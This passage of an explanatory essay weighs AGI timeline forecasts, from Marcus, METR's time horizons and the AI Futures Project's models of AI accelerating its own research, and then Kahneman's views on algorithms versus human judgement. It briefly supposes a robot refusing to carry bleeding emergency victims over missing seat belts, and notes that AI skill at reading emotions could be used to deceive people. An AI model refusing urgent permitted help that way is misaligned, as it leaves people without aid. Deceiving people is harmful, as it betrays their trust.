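Marcus's other short-term forecasts are also about the 2020s, and even if all of them proved right, that would not make 2053 to 2093 more likely than, say, 2035 to 2050. In June 2024, in *clarification from ray kurzweil*, he stood by his prediction of no AGI by 2029, the year in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he saw almost no chance of AGI within two to three years. There he used the definition given by a guest on Klein's podcast, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able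 to do by the end of 2027.

### Do the results of 2025 and 2026 refute him?

Critics can point to quick progress in areas where Marcus expected neural networks to do badly. In 2012 he predicted that neural networks would be useful but not good at abstraction or formal reasoning. He also dismissed a bold forecast about AI and mathematics by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as "pure fantasy". AI's mathematical results in 2025 and 2026 make that dismissal look badly overconfident. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has also grown quickly. Some of his smaller complaints are out of date too. In 2023 he mocked systems that could not check their answers against Wikipedia, but chatbots now look things up routinely, though they still make mistakes.

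AI's progress in mathematics weakens Marcus's argument because formal reasoning is near the centre of it, and because he included mathematical proofs in his own test for AGI. It does less damage to his view that general intelligence is far away, because he has long argued that machines master closed problems such as chess and Go, where the rules never change, well before open ones such as understanding a story. Mathematics suits computers unusually well because, unlike cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, it lets a system practise on huge numbers of problems with a program checking each formal proof.

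Marcus also replies, more ambitiously, that the recent progress proves him right. He told Greene that most of the gains of the past couple of years came from the "harness", the ordinary software that companies build around an LLM. It includes loops, if-then rules and tools for running code, all of which Marcus counts as symbolic AI. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), a summary of an on-stage interview, reports the same argument. Marcus says there that the major companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while still claiming in public that scaling will be enough.

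Marcus has a point. A language model that multiplies two large numbers by writing a short program gets its answer from explicit rules, which makes the answer more reliable. Anyone who claimed that a bigger network would need no such tools was wrong. But the companies did not hand-build a large store of common-sense knowledge, which Marcus had listed in 2023 as one of the two main things missing, and the network still decides what program to write and when to run it. So the software around the network is only partly what he asked for. His claim that this software produced most of the progress is hard to check from outside, because companies improve it and the networks at the same time.

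If Marcus is right about the harness, though, his dates should probably have moved earlier. In 2023 he thought the field might waste up to five more years before a substantial part of it looked beyond LLMs. By his own account, the richest AI companies are now doing so ahead of that schedule, with far more money than neurosymbolic researchers ever had. He could answer that loops and code interpreters are the easy part and that nobody has found a way to give machines a dependable model of the world. That would be a reasonable defence of "by 2100", but it would also mean that the progress he claims as a victory for symbolic AI has hardly brought AGI any closer.

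## Why do others expect AGI within a few years?

In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows its development much. The range attributed to Marcus starts about 25 years later. People who expect AGI this soon mainly point out that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks and have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. The heads of the leading AI companies say much the same but give fewer numbers.

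### What the company heads have said

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means by about 2030 if counted from April 2025. In 2022, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had named 2029. Later statements are mostly about narrower milestones.

| Who | When | Date given | For what |
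|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | May 2022 | By 2029 | AGI |
| Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | By April 2025 | Within five years | AGI |
| Altman | October 2025 | By March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Amodei | November 2026 | "In the near future" | AI that builds its own successor without human involvement |

Altman called his date an internal goal, which is different from a forecast, and added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Amodei wrote only that AI "may be capable" of building its successor soon, without giving a year or a probability.

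Amodei had sounded more confident in early 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and were starting to do doctoral and professional work. This was what he had expected, give or take a year or two. Patel says in his introduction that Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" in "just a few years", which is a more demanding milestone than most definitions of AGI.

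All four men have a financial interest in short timelines, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit staff more easily. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and xAI has raised $20 billion in one funding round, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. But the four men also see unreleased models and internal results, as their companies' researchers do.

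In September 2026 the same people called for slower progress. Amodei argued in an essay that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Business Standard reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward".

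The company heads' calls for a slowdown are modest evidence that they believe their own dates, since people selling a product rarely ask for limits on it, but little evidence that the dates are right. The evidence of sincerity is only modest because warnings can also advertise a product's power. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that, eleven days after listing its shares, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run, and that nobody outside the company can check the original schedule. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds were also due to buy them that day.

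So far, the slowdown would hardly change the dates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the measures in Amodei's second essay on the subject. The training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland estimated that doing this throughout the transition would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every leading company, which Lifland estimated would delay that milestone by three and a half to five months.

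### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, produces the measurements of AI progress that most influence these forecasts. Ordinary benchmarks are little help in tracking long-term trends, because AI systems soon score close to 100% and researchers have to replace the test with a harder one. METR instead put easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's first study combined three sets of tasks. One contained 66 small software tasks that take a person one to thirty seconds, and another contained research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

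METR has a model attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that links the model's chance of success to how long each task would take a skilled person. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

The curve can be written as

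chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.58. The same curve gives the model about a 72% chance on a one-hour task, and it reaches 95% only for tasks of about two minutes.

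To extrapolate, a forecaster needs a starting value, a doubling time and a target. METR's first study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that it was doubling every four months. The table starts from a horizon of five hours at the end of November 2025, close to the figure for Opus 4.5.

| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
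|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 3 | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| 160 hours (about a working month) | 5 | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 8.6 | October 2028 | December 2030 |

The two doubling times give dates nine months apart for a week's work and more than two years apart for a year's work. Every further doubling adds three months to the gap, so a small disagreement about the present trend leads to a large one about when AGI will arrive.

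METR can no longer easily check which column is right. In May 2026 it listed the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few long tasks to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. Extending the trend to a month or a year goes well past the range METR can measure.

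### Half the time, on tidy tasks

Few employers would give a month's work to someone who failed half the time, so a stricter target is completing tasks that take a working year with 80% success. Opus 4.5 managed 27 minutes at that success rate. Starting from there, AI would reach the target in December 2029 if task length doubles every four months, or in December 2032 if it doubles every seven. Those dates are 14 months and two years later, respectively, than the dates for 50% success.

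People who expect AGI soon can reply that this is only a delay. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length a fixed number of doublings later. It is less clear whether it does grow as fast. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. This is only one model, however, and METR had limited data on long tasks.

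The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because METR can only score a task that has a clear goal and a checkable result. Much real work consists of finding out what the goal is, coping with other people and noticing that something has gone wrong. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 AI had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension but was still useless for most tasks. It concludes that METR's first study provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The study came out in 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, so that exception is now out of date, but the warning about tests still applies.

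Malcolm Murray, a risk expert who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, made a similar objection to *AI 2027*. HotNews.ro quotes him as saying that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexities of the real world. He also expected "enormous inertia" to delay complete social change, an objection to forecasts of AI's effects rather than its arrival.

### The AI Futures Project's method

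To forecast AGI, the AI Futures Project first estimates when AI will be able to take over coding at an AI company (the automated coder), then models how much faster research will go with AI's help. Kokotajlo's main partner in this work is Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when *AI 2027* came out.

The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate the "effective compute" an automated coder would need. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a program that gets the same result from half the chips counts as a doubling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon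 from three years to one because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With this modest speedup, going from 27 minutes to a working year would take 29 months instead of 48. Nobody can yet test whether the speedup will happen.

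In August 2026 the group added two other inputs, revenue and coding uplift. Revenue presumably tracks how much useful work customers think AI does for them. Uplift, which the group prefers, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If AI doubles their speed, uplift is 2, and the part that AI has added is 2 − 1 = 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this added part grows exponentially:

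months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

The weakest part of this forecast is its estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers today. A METR study found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of 4 times on average. With a speedup of 1.2 and the same doubling time, the automated coder arrives in May 2029. With a speedup of 4 and the doubling time of about three and a half months that Kokotajlo derives from the company's surveys, it arrives in May 2027.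 Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a sensible compromise, but the date depends heavily on how far one trusts employees to judge their own speed.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the uncertain values in all three forecasts. It does partly answer the complaint that horizons are measured on tidy tasks, since uplift and revenue come from real work.

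### How AI could shorten its own development

The forecasters expect AGI soon after the automated coder because they assume that AI will do more and more of the research needed for the remaining steps.

How much this helps depends on how much of the work people keep. If AI does a share a of the work at s times human speed, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

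times as fast. Suppose that AI works ten times as fast as people. If it does half of the work, research goes 1.8 times as fast. At 80% of the work the figure is 3.6, at 90% it is 5.3, and at 100% it is 10. Handing over the last tenth nearly doubles the speed, so the pressure to remove people from the process grows as they do less of it.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) make this argument, known as Amdahl's law, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They cite a statement from Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human to respond. They also report that leading companies expect to automate AI research completely between 2027 and 2028. Amdahl's law explains the speed-up but also limits it, because experiments have to run on chips. If AI cannot make them run faster, they become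 the bottleneck once people are no longer involved.

Until recently there was little evidence that this was happening on a scale that mattered. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure.

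METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly to its use as a research assistant.

This is the best evidence so far for the feedback loop. It is better than anything the company heads have said because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it free use of their models. But the evidence has serious caveats. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than they should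 have to.

Employees also told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly considered this very weak evidence. The answers came from quick, informal polls, and a real 12-fold gain would be hard to reconcile with a mere doubling of the company's progress.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the report convincing, acknowledges that the released models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says the data from unreleased models rule this out. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected this kind of secrecy, with companies or governments increasingly keeping AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

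### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's changing dates

Both men's medians were already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* appeared. They then moved later still, and back again.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff of AI research | 2028 | After 2027 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
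| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In its *AI Futures Model*, published on December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project put full coding automation about three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 the project moved its estimates earlier. METR's newer figures showed faster growth, and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

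Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed more than their medians show. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle 80% for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They had worked on the same model and looked at the same evidence, but Lifland took much more seriously the possibility that some obstacle would hold up progress.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed both men's minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

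The whole team now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone normally comes after the automated coder, so Lifland had brought his dates forward by at least two years in a single update. The team's 35% to 65% chance for the automation of all white-collar work, the milestone closest to AGI, comes from the same update.

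The team reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

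The February date needs particular care. If the model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, then keeping only the runs that match it discards almost all of the model's runs and relies on the most extreme ones. Those runs might be right, but METR's estimate could also be too high, or the model could be wrong in a way that affects all its runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later.

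The other methods don't depend on those unusual runs, but they rely heavily on data from one company, including employees' estimates of their own productivity. The team published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors. The forecast moved this far in three months because of one partly censored report, so it could easily move back. Still, it would be odd to ignore the report just because it was surprising. The expected acceleration had been the most speculative part of *AI 2027*, and something like it seems to have occurred in at least one company.

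### Can the acceleration last?

So far, research has sped up while computing power was also growing quickly. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on chips forever, and the philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo partly agree. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly, and progress to slow as a result, before counting any help from AI.

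METR found that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. This only partly answers the objection, because progress might not continue at the new rate if computing power grew more slowly. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and had no confidence in this conclusion.

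The acceleration also depends on people for now. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the research feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining, and OpenAI likewise says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today. This is compatible with METR's result, because an assistant can double a team's speed without being able to replace it.

Even fully automated AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling in the quality of its software doubles the amount of research it can do. If each doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the one before, it takes only 90% as long, and progress keeps accelerating. If it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows down. At exactly twice as much, the pace stays constant. No company does AI research without human researchers,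 so nobody has measured this ratio under full automation.

People who expect AGI soon reply that the loop doesn't have to sustain itself yet, because AI's share of the work is still growing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into self-improvement. Later that month he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others in a paper that cited tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. That timeline fits a four-month doubling time much better than a seven-month one.

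Pachocki and Clark have a commercial interest in the subject through their employers, but Hinton and Bengio built their reputations as academics, so commercial motives can't explain the whole paper. The paper describes its extrapolations as tentative, and they cover only research projects, a much narrower target than all cognitive work. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because much of it is programming and many experiments produce a score. An AI that could run such projects might reach AGI soon afterwards by improving itself, or it might spend years stuck on work nobody knows how to score.

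## What did Daniel Kahneman say about AI and behavioural economics?

Daniel Kahneman thought AI would eventually outdo people at everything that takes intelligence, but he does not seem to have given a date for AGI. His main argument was that human judgement is so inconsistent that even a fairly crude algorithm can often improve on it.

Kahneman (1934–2024) was a psychologist at Princeton University who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. His research with Amos Tversky on how people judge probabilities and make choices helped found behavioural economics. In standard economic theory, people reason consistently and pursue their own interests. Behavioural economists study the limits of people's reasoning, willpower and selfishness, and how those limits affect markets.

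### Camerer's paper

Kahneman's fullest statement about AI was a reply to Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at the California Institute of Technology. Camerer wrote *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics* (2017) for a conference on the economics of AI, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held in September 2017. He used the term AI mainly for machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions.

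He proposed that economists use machine learning to search for the things that influence people's choices. Standard theory includes only prices, information and constraints, and behavioural economists add a few more, such as whether a person sees an outcome as a loss. A program can test hundreds of candidates at once. If these predict choices better than the theory's few variables do, the theory has left out something that influences choices.

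Camerer's two examples support different conclusions. In a bargaining experiment, pairs of players had ten seconds to divide a sum of $1 to $6 by moving cursors on a screen, and only one of them knew the sum. A program given only the cursor movements predicted which pairs would fail to agree about as well as one given only the sum. A program given both did substantially better, so how people bargained mattered as well as the amount at stake. The other example was a study by Alexander Peysakhovich and Jeffrey Naecker of how much 315 people would pay for simple gambles. A machine-learning model with 175 variables did no better than a version of prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky's theory of risky choice) with two adjustable numbers.

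Camerer next suggested that people make predictions much as badly run machine learning does. A program overfits when it learns coincidences in its training examples along with the real patterns, so it does well on those examples and worse on new ones. Programmers prevent this by making the program ignore most of the variables. Camerer thinks people find that very hard, because it means ignoring information right in front of them.

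His evidence includes an experiment that Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real man in four instalments, and after each one they answered 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality. Guessing would have got 20% right. The readers got 26% right after the first three sentences and 28% after reading everything, but their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students. An overfitted program has the same problem, since every extra variable improves its score on the training examples without making it better at new cases.

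People may also learn too little from their mistakes. Suppose a college admissions officer believes that musicians make good students, then admits a punk drummer who drops out. She could put less weight on music, or she could keep her theory by making an exception for drummers and learn almost nothing.

Finally, Camerer said that companies can use AI either to make up for people's limits or to exploit them. Netflix members tend to lose interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking for something to watch, so good recommendations help them. But a shop can use similar methods to work out the most each customer would pay. Camerer suspects that personalised prices will harm consumers overall in many industries, especially people who buy out of habit.

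### Kahneman's reply

Kahneman's remarks at the conference later appeared as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019). He liked the idea of using machine learning to find new variables. He said psychologists accept a theory that explains very little of people's behaviour if the result is statistically significant, and dismiss the rest as noise. Machine learning could look for new hypotheses in what they had dismissed.

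Kahneman was less convinced that human intelligence is a weak version of artificial intelligence. He agreed that overfitting could model some human overconfidence, but he thought, without explaining why, that the processes behind it were quite different in people and in software. Camerer had suggested testing the idea by running machine learning badly on purpose and seeing whether its mistakes resemble people's. Even a close match would not fully answer Kahneman's objection, because different processes can produce the same mistakes.

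Kahneman mostly discussed whether there would be anything left that only people could do, and he saw no reason to think so. He described the brain as an extraordinarily efficient computer made of meat, but said "there is no magic there". He thought it was far too soon to say what the limits of AI were, because deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had taken off only eight years earlier.

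Kahneman thought Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was probably wrong when he told the conference that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. People respond strongly to an expressive face, especially one shaped like a baby's, and engineers can give a robot such a face. Kahneman could imagine many old people preferring the care of a friendly robot, with a name and an always pleasant personality, to that of their own children.

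Kahneman ended with a story about a novelist planning a book about a love triangle between two people and a robot. The novelist had asked him how the robot would differ from the people. Kahneman replied that it would be better at statistical reasoning, less fond of stories, much more emotionally intelligent, and wiser. By wisdom he meant breadth, or not taking too narrow a view of a problem.

The claim about statistics is the safest, since Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly people reason about probability. The claim about emotional intelligence relied on his assertion, made without citing a study, that AI already read faces better than people did. He gave a better argument in a 2018 interview with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman*. He imagined a robot that watches a couple at home over time.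 Whatever one robot learned, all the others would learn too, so their skill would grow very quickly. That is a good reason to expect robots to get better at reading emotions, but the same skill can be used to deceive people, and most people want more than that from a companion.

Whether a robot would be wiser depends heavily on how Kahneman defines wisdom. A system that takes in more facts has a broader view, but something still has to determine which facts matter and whose interests come first.

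### Bias and noise

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. One person may judge the same case differently in the morning and the afternoon, or two people who do the same job may disagree about it. In *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Kahneman told the economist Tyler Cowen how he became interested in the subject. An insurance company had about 50 underwriters price the same realistic cases. Its executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average price. The actual difference, which nobody at the company had suspected, was 50%, as if one had asked for $7,500 and the other for $12,500.

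Bias, in contrast, is an error that the judgements share on average. The two add up neatly if we measure overall error by squaring each person's error and taking the average, which statisticians call the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose the right premium is $100, and four underwriters ask for $90, $110, $130 and $150.

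| Quote | Error | Error squared | Distance from the average quote ($120) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | −10 | 100 | −30 | 900 |
| $110 | 10 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| $130 | 30 | 900 | 10 | 100 |
| $150 | 50 | 2,500 | 30 | 900 |
| Average | 20 | 900 | 0 | 500 |

The bias is 20, so bias squared is 400. Noise squared is 500, which brings the mean squared error to 900. Taking $20 off every quote would remove only the bias and cut the error to 500. Getting everyone to ask for $120 would remove only the noise and cut the error to 400, even though all four quotes would still be $20 too high. This is why Kahneman thought noise was worth reducing even where nobody knows how to reduce the bias.

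A company can also measure noise without knowing the right price, because it only needs to see how much the quotes vary. It can reduce noise by averaging. If people's errors are independent, the average of n judgements has 1/√n times the noise of a single one. Four interviewers, the minimum that Kahneman said Google used for each job candidate, would therefore halve it. He exaggerated when he told Cowen that twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise, because about 29% of it would remain.

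Averaging estimates does not reduce bias, and Kahneman warned that people become more confident in a biased view when others share it. He gave an example of a shared bias to Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2021. In the example, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Nobel Prize-Winner Daniel Kahneman Just Explained What He's Learned About AI Outsmarting Humans* (2021) recounts, people estimate the grade point average of a student about to graduate after hearing only that she could read fluently at the age of four. Many say 3.7 or 3.8 out of 4. They decide how clever she must be, then choose an equally impressive grade.

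This ignores how weakly early reading predicts university grades. Suppose the average grade is 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the student's early reading was 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the correlation between early reading and grades is 0.3. Predicting a grade that is also 1.5 standard deviations above average gives 3.1 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 3.7. The best prediction is 3.1 + 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.4, or about 3.3. A simple statistical program would make this correction automatically, but averaging the predictions of a thousand people who all made the same mistake would still give 3.7.

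### Do simple rules beat experts?

Kahneman's advice in 2017 was to "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". The evidence for this is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Camerer counts 22 of them, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the average clinician. By his count, clinicians were more accurate on average in only six of the 117 studies in a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues.

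The formulas can be very crude. Robyn Dawes gave equal weight to the test scores, undergraduate grades and college quality of people who had applied for a doctorate in psychology at the University of Oregon. The total correlated 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's scores. These figures are rough because they cover only the 111 students who got in and stayed. Some of the professors had probably also scored the same students as applicants, but that should have helped the committee.

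Kahneman was most impressed that formulas written to predict only a clinician's judgements predicted the actual outcomes better than the clinician did. Such a formula applies the rule that the clinician roughly follows, without the clinician's departures from it. Kahneman concluded that a major limit on human performance is "not bias, it is just noise".

Dawes's figures suggest that this was too simple. Replacing the Oregon committee with a formula that imitated it consistently raised the correlation with later ratings only from 0.19 to 0.25, while giving the three facts equal weight raised it to 0.48. The committee was inconsistent, but its larger problem seems to have been that it weighted the evidence wrongly.

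Only some of people's departures from a formula are noise. In the few studies where people had judged the same cases twice, Camerer found that only about 40% of the variation that the formulas did not explain was random. People would repeat the rest, either because of a lasting quirk or because they knew something that the formula left out. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch found signs of such knowledge in 1990, when they studied managers' forecasts of product sales and coupon use. The part of the forecasts that a statistical model could not explain had a correlation of about 0.30 with what happened. Averaging the managers' forecasts with the model's gave substantially better predictions than the model alone.

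Kahneman thought partnerships between people and AI would not last. He told Cowen that teams of chess grandmasters and programs had once been stronger than programs alone, but that the programs no longer needed the grandmasters. He expected the same in many other fields, and said it was already happening in the diagnosis of skin disease. Chess suits programs unusually well, though, because all the relevant information is on the board. A sales manager may know that a rival is about to cut its prices, and still has something to add until someone enters that information into the program's data.

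### Where algorithms go wrong

An algorithm can be consistent and still be badly biased. If a program asked for $140 every time in the insurance example, it would have no noise but a mean squared error of 1,600, compared with the underwriters' 900. Kahneman said that even an algorithm that does not do very well can beat people by removing the noise, but this is true only if any error it adds through bias is smaller than the error it removes by eliminating noise.

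Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) reports that two speakers at a December 2020 debate were worried about such biases. Margaret Mitchell, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said human biases and values enter an AI system at every stage, from training data to output. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, added that biased systems strengthen the biases of the people who use them. If she is right, asking people to check the algorithm is a weaker safeguard than it may seem.

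A program may still be easier to correct than a profession. An auditor can test the program on thousands of invented cases, find out whom it treats unfairly, and change it once for everyone. Judges are harder to study. In *Daniel Kahneman* (Adams, 2021), an interview for the *Observer*, Kahneman said he had often talked to judges about measuring the noise in their decisions, but that it wasn't in the judiciary's interest to investigate itself.

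Algorithms can also fail in situations that their training data did not cover. A reader of Digitopoly's *Kahneman on AI versus Humans* gave the example of an emergency in Las Vegas, when people took bleeding victims away in taxis and on the backs of trucks. The reader argued that a robot would have refused because there weren't enough seat belts. A program that had learned only from ordinary journeys might well refuse. Kahneman said that robots would be wiser once they had learned enough, so such failures are less of a problem for his prediction, but that condition also makes it almost impossible to refute.

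Kahneman allowed people to overrule a machine only on narrow grounds. For example, a banker should stop a loan that a computer has approved if the applicant has just been arrested for fraud. A feeling that the computer is wrong is not enough, because in most experiments people who overrode formulas did worse than if they had followed the formulas. This rule is sensible as long as people can tell a new fact from a strong feeling.

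Resistance from the public and from experts delays the use of AI but not its invention. Adams quotes Kahneman as saying that AI's mistakes look "completely foolish to humans, or almost evil", and that it would not be enough for driverless cars to be a lot safer than human drivers. Experts can be just as reluctant. Camerer had never persuaded a graduate admissions committee at either of two universities to calculate statistical ratings, even just to weed out hopeless applications.

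Kahneman's contrast between noisy people and consistent machines also applies better to a fixed formula than to a large language model. These models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Slightly rewording the question can also change the answer. A company can turn the randomness down, or ask the question twelve times and average the answers, which costs far less than employing twelve underwriters. But those answers will tend to share the same biases. A language model may still be less noisy than the experts it replaces, but someone has to measure that for each task.

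### Common sense and the two systems

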